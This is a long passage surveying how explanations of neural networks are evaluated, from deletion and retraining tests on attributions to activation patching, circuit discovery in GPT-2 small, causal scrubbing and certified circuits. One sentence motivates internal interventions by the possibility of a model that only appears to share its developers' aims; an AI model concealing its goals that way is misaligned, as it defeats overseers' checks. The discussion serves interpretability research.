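Developers of explanation methods also had a practical reason to want an automatic score, because there were more and more methods and they often disagreed. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. To choose between methods, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in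 the Image Domain*, scored 14 of them on 256 images from each of eight data sets, or more than 28,000 pairs of method and image. A user study of that size would be impractical, especially if it had to be repeated after every change to a method. A deletion test needs only the model and some computing time, and other researchers can rerun it.

### From a ranking to a score

The basic test has five steps:

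1. Run the model on the whole input and record the probability it gives to its chosen answer.
2. Rank the inputs by their attribution scores.
3. Remove the highest-ranked input, run the model again and record the new probability for the same answer.
4. Remove the next input as well, and continue down the ranking.
5. Plot the probability against the number of inputs removed, and take the area under the curve.

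Gevaert and colleagues calculate the area as an average:

deletion score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L) ÷ L

Here p₁ is the probability after removing one input, p₂ is the probability after removing two, and L is the largest number of inputs removed. A lower score is better, because removing the most important inputs first should make the probability fall quickly.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.90 that this review is favourable: "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending moving." One explanation ranks "superb" first, then "moving", "acting" and "ending". Removing the words in that order lowers the probability to 0.60, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, which average to a deletion score of 0.41. Another explanation ranks the same words "acting", "ending", "moving", "superb". The probabilities are then 0.88, 0.86, 0.60 and 0.30, and the score is 0.66. A lower score is better, so the test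 favours the first explanation, whose order lowers the probability sooner.

Samek and colleagues introduced an early version of this test for images, often called pixel flipping. It replaced blocks of pixels, such as nine by nine, with random noise, according to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022). Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 blocks, about a sixth of the image, and averaged the curves over many images.

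Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion tests in 2018 along with RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. Their deletion test replaces pixels with a plain colour until none of the original image is left. In one of their examples, covering about 4% of the pixels in the order given by RISE changed the classification. Hama and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross, which they take to mean that the model stopped recognising the bird after losing about 27% of the pixels. The score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are removed, so it does not by itself identify the point at which the classification changed. A sudden drop from certainty to zero at 27% would give a score of 0.27, but so would a steady decline that reached zero at 54%.

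The insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the real pixels, most important first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred copy over a grey one because the model might classify an oval patch of pixels on plain grey as a balloon.

For text, DeYoung and colleagues defined two simpler scores in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models:

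comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the named words)

sufficiency gap = p(whole input) − p(named words alone)

If an explanation of the review names "superb" and "moving", its comprehensiveness is 0.50, because removing those words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40. If the model still gives 0.85 with only those two words as input, the sufficiency gap is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a small gap. Comprehensiveness corresponds to one point on the deletion curve, and the sufficiency gap to one point on the insertion curve.

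The number of words an explanation names matters, because one that named the entire review would have a sufficiency gap of zero but be uninformative. Redundancy can also mislead the test. If the review also contained "a triumph", the model's output might stay at 0.88 after "superb" and "moving" were deleted, even though the model had used both. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently. They do not endorse the assumption, but report that researchers rely on it. SHAP's scores estimate Shapley values, a concept from game theory. Hama and colleagues prove that when inputs interact, ranking them by their exact Shapley values does not always give the best insertion or deletion score, so SHAP could estimate the values perfectly and still score below another method.

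### The damage that deletion leaves behind

After two deletions, the review reads "The plot drags, but the acting is and the ending." A model trained on complete sentences may respond unpredictably to a broken one, just as an image model may to a photograph with grey holes in it. The main objection to deletion tests is that such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the score is the same whether the model has lost the evidence it relied on or is reacting to the damage.

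The result of a deletion test depends heavily on what replaces the deleted input. Gevaert and colleagues compare three ways to fill a deleted pixel. Using the average colour of the data set is simple, but a pixel that was already close to average hardly changes. Random values destroy more of the original, but they add sharp speckles that photographs rarely contain. A blur of the surrounding pixels looks more natural, but it can leave much of the information in place. The same problem arises with other kinds of data, such as blood sugar readings, where Hama and colleagues note that zero would be a poor replacement because no living patient has that reading.

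Gevaert and colleagues limit the damage to the image by deleting at most 15% of its pixels. They also compare each explanation method with a baseline that assigns importance at random. Random deletions damage the image too, so a method that does no better than the baseline hasn't been shown to identify important pixels. But the comparison doesn't fully account for the damage, because scattered random holes affect an image differently from one large hole over a bird's head.

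### Retraining the model on damaged inputs

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which retrains the model on images with pixels deleted. They train a classifier and use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image. They then replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 10%, with a fixed colour, train a new classifier on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this for larger percentages. Because the new classifier was trained on images with deleted pixels, a loss of accuracy should reflect the missing evidence rather than the unfamiliarity of the altered images. The attribution method does well if accuracy falls much further than it does after random deletions.

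Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison, arguing that it tests the data instead of the original model. Suppose the film reviews also include star ratings, and the original model ignores the stars and relies on words such as "superb". A faithful explanation names those words. ROAR deletes them and trains a new model, which learns to use the stars and is still accurate, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score.

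An unfaithful explanation can also get a good ROAR score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) gives an example with two-pixel images in which the first pixel alone determines the correct label. One attribution map shows which pixel the model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. The other map always ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the model does, so it contains no information about the model. It still gets the better ROAR score, because deleting the first pixel from every image leaves the retrained classifier nothing to learn from.

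Sarpong and Commey still consider ROAR one of the more defensible measures of faithfulness because it controls for the change in the inputs. But it does so by replacing the model being explained with a retrained one. ROAR can show that a method finds pixels that carry information about the label, but concluding that the original model used those pixels requires assuming that both models rely on the same evidence.

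### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining created a further problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and deletion replaces it with a grey patch. A classifier retrained on these images can get every answer right from the position of the patch, so accuracy does not fall and the good method appears to have failed.

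Rong and colleagues tested how much this matters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier only on masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution method would delete, without the pixel values. For one method, the classifier's accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full photographs.

They describe the leak with an identity from information theory, in which "information" means information about the image's class:

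information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels, given the mask + information in the mask − mask information that the altered image hides

Researchers want to measure the first term on the right. If the holes are a uniform grey, the classifier can detect exactly where they are. The altered image then reveals the whole mask, so the last term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

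ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills in deleted pixels so that the deletions are hard to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners, and adds a little noise. With this filling, retraining made little difference to the ranking of attribution methods, so ROAD omits it. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

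Rong and colleagues also measured how well different versions of the test agree. A researcher can delete the most important pixels first and hope for a large drop, or delete the least important first and hope for a small one. If both versions measure faithfulness, they should rank attribution methods similarly. With eight methods, the rank correlations were:

| Rankings compared | Uniform filling | Filling from neighbours |
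|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When the deleted pixels were filled uniformly, different deletion orders produced unrelated rankings. The correlations rose sharply once the holes were harder to see, which suggests that the filling caused much of the disagreement. Even with a correlation of 0.61, two researchers could still choose different methods as best. Rong and colleagues do not think the rankings necessarily should agree perfectly, because a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

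### Better scores from blurring the explanation

Researchers kept using ROAR despite these criticisms, and Song and colleagues list studies that adopted it as recently as 2025. Their own 2026 experiments show that both ROAR and ROAD scores can improve for reasons unrelated to the model. They blurred finished attribution maps without using the model or the image, which cannot add information about the model, by a theorem called the data processing inequality. They compared blurred and original maps across three data sets, nine kinds of map and three deletion rates, making 81 comparisons each for ROAR and ROAD. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78.

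Blurring may make a noisy map more accurate, because averaging neighbouring scores may bring the important regions to the top of the ranking even though it adds no information. But another of their experiments makes it hard to explain the whole effect this way. They deleted half the pixels at random from photographs of birds and retrained the classifier, which was still 71% accurate. When they instead deleted one randomly placed rectangle covering half the image, accuracy fell to 28%. If a method counted as faithful whenever it clearly beat random pixels, a random rectangle would count as faithful, although it uses no knowledge of the model.

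The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Scattered holes leave enough of every part of the bird to recognise it, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole head. Blurred maps produce more compact holes. Across the unblurred maps, Song and colleagues found that smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the data set and deletion rate. Some of the improvements included in the counts of 76 and 78 were small, and the 81 comparisons are not independent. Results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse to begin with. All the experiments used images, so the bias may be weaker in text. Song and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the smoothness of each map alongside its score rather than abandon either test.

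Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. A pixel keeps all its information until it is deleted, so if either of two pixels is enough to identify the class, accuracy falls only when both are gone. Two explanations that rank those pixels in opposite orders then get the same score. Park and colleagues propose shifting the whole image gradually away from the features in the attribution map, then using an image generator to make the result look natural. Their version still retrains the classifier, so it is also open to the objection that it no longer tests the original model.

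### Which score to believe

Disagreement between measures goes well beyond the order of deletion. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the attribution method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Gevaert and colleagues tested a larger set of measures and confirmed that the measures seem to capture different properties. They also found that results on one data set do not necessarily carry over to another.

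Some of these conflicts are legitimate because the tests measure different things. Hama and colleagues describe an image that an attacker has altered in a few pixels to change its classification. If the test replaces pixels of the original image with those of the altered one, a few replacements are enough to change the model's answer. If the test starts from a blurred image and restores the original, it may take many pixels to recover the answer. The first test measures what separates these two images, while the second measures what the model needs to recognise the object at all. Readers can't tell which of these a researcher measured if she reports only "the faithfulness score".

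As of 2026, Sarpong and Commey advise against treating any single measure as authoritative. They recommend using several different ones and reporting where they conflict. This is sensible, but measures can share a bias, as ROAR and ROAD do towards smooth maps. Agreement between such measures is no evidence of faithfulness, so researchers need a way to check the measures against the truth.

### Networks whose reasons are known in advance

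To test explanations against a known answer, researchers have often designed a data set in which they know which features determine the label, trained a network on it and treated those features as the correct explanation. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that a network may not use all of those features. They trained one on images designed so that objects at the centre and at the edge both mattered to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An explanation that named the central objects would have matched the design of the data but misdescribed the network.

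Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand. Their main network takes an image with patches of several colours and identifies which colour covers the most pixels. It detects each colour, counts its pixels and compares the totals. Every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background does not matter, so the correct attribution is known for every image.

They also built a version that imitates the effect of out-of-distribution inputs. It behaves the same way on ordinary images, but any unfamiliar colour activates extra channels with random connections to the counting stage, which makes the output erratic. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the known answer, then checked whether three perturbation tests produced the same ranking. The tests were insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which removes random groups of pixels and checks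 whether the change in output matches the sum of their attribution scores.

| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, erratic on unfamiliar colours | Rank correlation with the truth, stable on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This is the most direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection, because the two networks differ only in how they handle unfamiliar colours. The insertion test became useless, while the other two got worse but kept some value. Even without erratic behaviour (right-hand column), insertion reached only 0.42, so these tests have other problems besides damage to the input.

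Tests on the same network revealed faults in the attribution methods. Integrated Gradients compares an image with a blank one. When Zhang and colleagues used the true background, a very dark grey, as the blank image, the method passed their threshold for matching the known answer. It failed when they used pure black, a common default that is barely distinguishable from that grey by eye. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer.

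Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-built network that counts colours is very different from a trained one. The hand-built network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, and it handles only images. A method that passes the test may still fail on a network that works differently. Failure is more informative, because a method said to work on any network should work on this one.

Sarpong and Commey describe an alternative by Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut in a text classifier's training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. After verifying that the trained classifier depends on the shortcut, they check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. The classifier is much closer to the models people use, but the researchers know only about the shortcut they planted, and the classifier may also rely on others.

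## Judging explanations by changing the model's internal activations

Researchers test explanations of a model's internal process, such as circuits and feature labels, by changing the model's activations. Deleting "superb" from a film review can show that the model's output depends on the word, but testing a claim about how the model uses the word requires changing what happens inside it. For example, if a component represents which of two people a sentence is about, then altering it should make the model pick the other person. Even a plausible explanation is wrong or incomplete if such a prediction fails.

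Neural networks suit this kind of experiment better than most things scientists study, because a researcher can read every activation, overwrite one of them exactly, and rerun the same input as often as needed. A surgeon who damages one region of an animal's brain may also disturb neighbouring regions, and cannot repeat the trial on the undamaged brain.

Changing a model's activations also shows whether its answer depends on the information they contain, which reading them does not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 used small classifiers to build a rich catalogue of that information. But a classifier might recover the length of a sentence from a layer even if the model never uses length to produce its answer. Barez and colleagues want evidence from interventions for safety reasons, because tests of outward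 behaviour may miss a model that only appears to share its developers' aims.

### From drug trials to neurons

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how a treatment produces its effect. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure, which would make blood pressure a mediator. Vig and colleagues brought the idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which studied gender bias. They treated neurons and other internal components as mediators between a change in the input and its effect on the output. If a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she", a researcher can change "nurse" to "man" and measure how much of the resulting shift towards "he" passes through one component.

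Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and process them in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used interventions to find where a transformer retrieves a fact. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes their method, causal tracing, in three steps. The researcher records the probability of the correct answer, adds random noise to the subject of the sentence and records the probability again, then repeats the noisy run with one internal state restored to its original value. The states that brought the correct answer back were mostly in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token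 of the subject. Meng and colleagues then checked this result by rewriting facts in the network at various layers and tokens. The rewrites worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which roughly matched the tracing results.

### Patching one component at a time

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the general procedure with two prompts about landmarks:

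1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. The right answer is "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

If the model now leans towards Paris, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. To measure how far it leans, researchers often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them to probabilities. The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is the logit difference, and the recovery score compares this difference across the three runs:

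recovery score = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The score is (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

Zhang and Nanda write that the score typically lies between 0 and 1, but the formula does not guarantee it. If the patched difference were 4, the score would be 1.25. This can happen if some components in the clean run make "Paris" less likely, since the patch may restore a component that makes it more likely without restoring those. A patch that moves the model further towards "Rome" gives a negative score. The score is also unstable when the clean and corrupted runs give similar results, because the denominator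 is close to zero. With a clean difference of 1.0 and a corrupted difference of 0.9, a patch that adds 0.2 scores 2.

One patch tests one component on one pair of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, notes that in practice researchers repeat the test across layers, text positions and many prompt pairs.

### Sufficient, necessary and redundant parts

The patch above puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. If it restores the answer, the activation was sufficient to do so. Researchers can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run, and if that destroys the answer, the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They imagine a network in which components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds into the output. The results of patching one component at a time depend on how C combines A and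 B:

| What C needs | Clean activation into corrupted run | Corrupted activation into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Only patching C restores the behaviour | Patching A, B or C breaks the behaviour |
| Either A or B | Patching A, B or C restores the behaviour | Only patching C breaks the behaviour |

When C needs both A and B, restoring only A has no effect because B is still corrupted. *PatchLens* therefore goes too far when it concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information lies elsewhere, since A may hold part of what C needs. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only A has no effect because B still supplies what C needs. A test of necessity that corrupts them one at a time would miss both, although both are working.

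Sufficiency also doesn't show that other components are unnecessary. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize" because its saved activation already includes the head's effect, but the head is still necessary. Similarly, restoring the whole final layer would bring back any behaviour without explaining it.

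Path patching, a finer version of activation patching, changes only what one component sends to one other component. Unlike ordinary patching, it can show whether an attention head affects the output only through a later head or also directly.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

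A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the work to a circuit of 26 heads, in which three main groups correspond to the three steps:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal where the name appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence and steer the next group away from "John".
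- Name mover heads draw on the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two smaller groups detect the repetition in another way. Another group, the negative name movers, makes the model less likely to predict the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they patched the path to the output with the head's activation from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Patching any one of three heads in the last layers greatly reduced the logit difference, and they called these heads name movers. They also tested whether the three heads copy names in general. In more than 95% of cases, the name a head read was among the five tokens its output favoured most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then traced the heads that influence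 the name movers, and the heads that influence those.

Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit. A researcher who had tested only whether the name movers were necessary might have concluded that they hardly mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such compensation is usually partial. In one study they cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the loss, which leaves an effect large enough to notice.

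### Three scores for the circuit

Wang and colleagues then asked whether the 26 heads were a good account of the model. To switch off a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes any sign of who appears twice. In their notation, M is the full model, C is the circuit with all other heads switched off, K is a set of heads within the circuit, v is a single head, and F is the average logit difference. They calculated:

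faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness tests whether a circuit leaves out redundant parts of the model. If a model ran two identical circuits in parallel, either one alone would be faithful. Switching off the heads in the known circuit would reveal the other, because the model would still work while the circuit would not. This gap between model and circuit, called the incompleteness, should be small for every set K of heads switched off. There are too many sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues tested random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets built by a search that adds one head at a time to maximize the gap. Random sets and whole groups gave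 small gaps, but the search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference.

The minimality score checks whether a circuit includes unnecessary heads. For each head in their circuit, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once that set was removed, also removing the head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This threshold is low, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

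A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. The simpler circuit, which omitted the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so the less complete explanation scored better on faithfulness. Random knockouts showed that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly in the search for the worst case.

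The circuit also led to a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should make errors more common. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John handed over the drink, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the result is still useful evidence because the prediction went beyond the sentences used to find the circuit and could easily have failed.

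The explanation covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and when they did switch off every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with the unexplained MLPs.

### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the measure

A patching result depends on how the two prompts differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to show how a researcher can choose this difference to isolate one kind of information. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds those that register the language. Patching does not find components that behave the same way on both prompts, so comparing prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden would not find a component that registers only that the answer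 is a country.

Ablation is less selective because it removes everything a component carries. Setting an activation to zero may also give later components a value they never received in training. Replacing the activation with its average is somewhat better. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to use activations from a second prompt, which tend to keep the model closer to its normal operation.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the type of corruption matters by comparing the random noise of causal tracing with swapping key words for similar ones, such as one landmark for another. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, but the peak nearly vanished with swapped words. Across various settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. In the indirect-object task, the two methods picked out different heads, and noise made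 one of the duplicate token heads look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, so they recommend swapping words rather than adding noise. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

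Zhang and Nanda prefer measuring the logit difference to measuring the probability of the right answer, because components that work against the right answer may not show up in its probability. If "Paris" already has a probability near zero in the corrupted run, a component that lowers it further barely changes it.

Even with both recommendations, patching single heads detected only one of the three name movers. Every head it detected belonged to the published circuit, but a researcher who relied on this method alone would have missed much of the mechanism. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole circuit requires path patching and extensive manual inspection.

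Heimersheim and Nanda recommend searching for a circuit with prompts that differ in only one respect, because these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupting all the components outside it, and checking that the model still shows the behaviour.

### Testing what each part carries

A high faithfulness score shows that a set of heads is nearly enough for a task, but not that the heads do the jobs their names suggest. Wang and colleagues directly tested their hypothesis that the heads that detect repetition output the position of the earlier "John" rather than the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had a different repeated name in the same position, the logit difference hardly changed. When they altered the position information instead, the logit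 difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends this kind of swap to an entire explanation. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of what each part of the model computes and which other parts it depends on. Throughout the model, she then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the replacement should not matter. For example, a head that supposedly outputs only a position can receive its activation from any sentence with the same position, while a component that supposedly plays no role can receive one from a random sentence. She then measures how much of the model's performance remains. If the model relies on something that the explanation leaves out, the replacements will disrupt it and performance will fall.

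Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed, compares the network with an algorithm by matching each of the algorithm's intermediate values to particular activations. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two and store the subtotal in a certain group of neurons. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but overwrites those neurons with their activations from 4 + 5 + 6. The algorithm's subtotal would be 9 instead of 3, so the network should answer 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the explanation's score is the share of swaps for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

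Interchange interventions change the network's activations in the same way as activation patching, and Heimersheim and Nanda treat the two terms as synonyms. Ordinary patching counts a shift towards the clean answer as success, whereas an interchange intervention succeeds only if the network gives the particular answer that the explanation predicts, often one that is wrong for both inputs. This is unlikely to happen by accident. The test also requires an explanation precise enough to predict an answer, which "these heads matter for the task" is not.

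### Automated searches and their controls

Finding the indirect-object circuit took extensive manual work, and exact patching is slow for large models. GPT-2 small alone has about 32,000 connections between components (Khadka, 2026, *MechRL*). Researchers therefore estimate the effect of patching each connection from the output's sensitivity to small changes. One method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages that sensitivity over several points between the corrupted input and the clean one. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) describes EAP-IG's performance as state-of-the-art, citing MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

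Khadka used EAP-IG to shortlist 3,000 connections for each behaviour, then trained a second program to prune them. The faithfulness score compares the circuit's probabilities for the next token with the full model's:

faithfulness = 1 − (divergence of the circuit from the model ÷ divergence with every connection cut)

An automated search may find a circuit that exploits the score, so Khadka added three controls. First, the circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Second, removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the behaviour. Third, a random circuit of the same size should fail, which plays the same role as a placebo explanation in a human study. Khadka tried the program on seven behaviours outside its training. It returned circuits of 480 to 1,175 connections. Removing them reduced each behaviour to about zero, and the random circuits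 failed.

Khadka automates the search but not the interpretation. A list of 480 connections shows where in the network a behaviour arises, but someone still has to work out what each component does to produce it.

Automated methods have also made it practical to test larger models. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studied two language models that accept both speech and text. Each model received a recording and a text that contradicted each other, for example on whether closed or open stations appear in normal font. Both models tended to follow the text. Cho and colleagues used a method related to EAP-IG to find a circuit for each kind of input, then removed one circuit at a time. Without the text circuit, the models followed the recording more often in all eight combinations of model and task, in one case 95% of the time instead of 18%. Without the audio circuit, they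 followed the recording less often in seven of the eight.

Finding that opposite interventions have mostly opposite effects is better evidence than a drop in performance, which almost any serious damage to a model could cause. In the eighth case, which used sentences with and without a negation, removing the audio circuit slightly increased one model's use of the recording, from 40% to 45%. The circuits were also large, containing 20% of the components in one model and 10% in the other.

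### What certified circuits guarantee

Replacing a few of the examples that researchers use to find a circuit can produce a different circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running a search method on many versions of the example set, each with a random selection of examples deleted. They certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in nearly all the runs, and as outside it if it is absent from nearly all. They leave the remaining, unstable components out of the final circuit.

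They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, these certified decisions stay the same after any r changes to the example set, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log(p), rounded down

The probability of deleting each example is p, and τ is the share of runs that must agree. In the main image experiments, p is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, which gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger example sets, the guarantee can cover up to 59 changes.

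On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was as accurate as one found by EAP-IG and had 58% fewer connections. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but a circuit that succeeds where the model fails does not describe what the model does with those photographs. The circuits' high score may partly reflect how accuracy was measured. They test a circuit for crocodiles only on pictures of crocodiles, so a network that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%.

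Anani and colleagues' theorem proves only that the circuit is stable, although they also write that their circuits provably reflect the concept rather than quirks of the examples. If every photograph of a crocodile also showed water, a component that detects water could appear in every run and be certified.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a different guarantee, about the circuit's behaviour. They use software that can prove facts about a network for a continuous range of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount. With it, they find circuits whose output provably stays within a fixed distance of the full model's across that range. They can also prove this for a range of replacement activations outside the circuit, so the result no longer depends on choosing zeros or averages as the replacements.

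For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sample inputs. On a standard set of handwritten digits, 19% of the resulting circuits stayed close to the model throughout the range. All of the certified circuits did. They were slightly larger, with about 16 neurons instead of 13, and each took about ten minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can look minimal when it is not. It may break when any single component is removed but still work when two are removed together, for example if their effects cancel out. Under certain conditions on the ranges, their method guarantees that no combination of components can be removed without breaking the circuit. They have applied it only to small image networks, because the proof software cannot yet handle the largest models.

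## Why the two research communities accept different evidence

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in GPT-2 small for faithfulness, completeness and minimality without human participants. An HCI researcher would still want to know who had used the explanation and what it helped them do better. Several teams have counted how often researchers test explanations on people, with results ranging from 0.7% to 22% of papers.

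### Four counts of human studies

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 explainability papers claimed. The papers appeared at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 56% of the papers tested faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With only about one check per question, either figure could be wrong by several points, but errors of that size would not close the 45-point gap between them.

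*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22% included user studies. Fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited domain experts, so only about 5% of all the papers tested a method on the kind of person it was meant for. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing, which would satisfy neither community.

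The difference between 22% and 11% probably reflects the choice of conferences more than a change over time. Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers with user studies stayed near 20% from year to year. Moshkovitz and colleagues also applied their questions to smaller samples of 2025 papers from two of the twelve conferences that Nauta and colleagues covered. They found user studies in 19% of the papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% of those from ACL, a language-processing conference.

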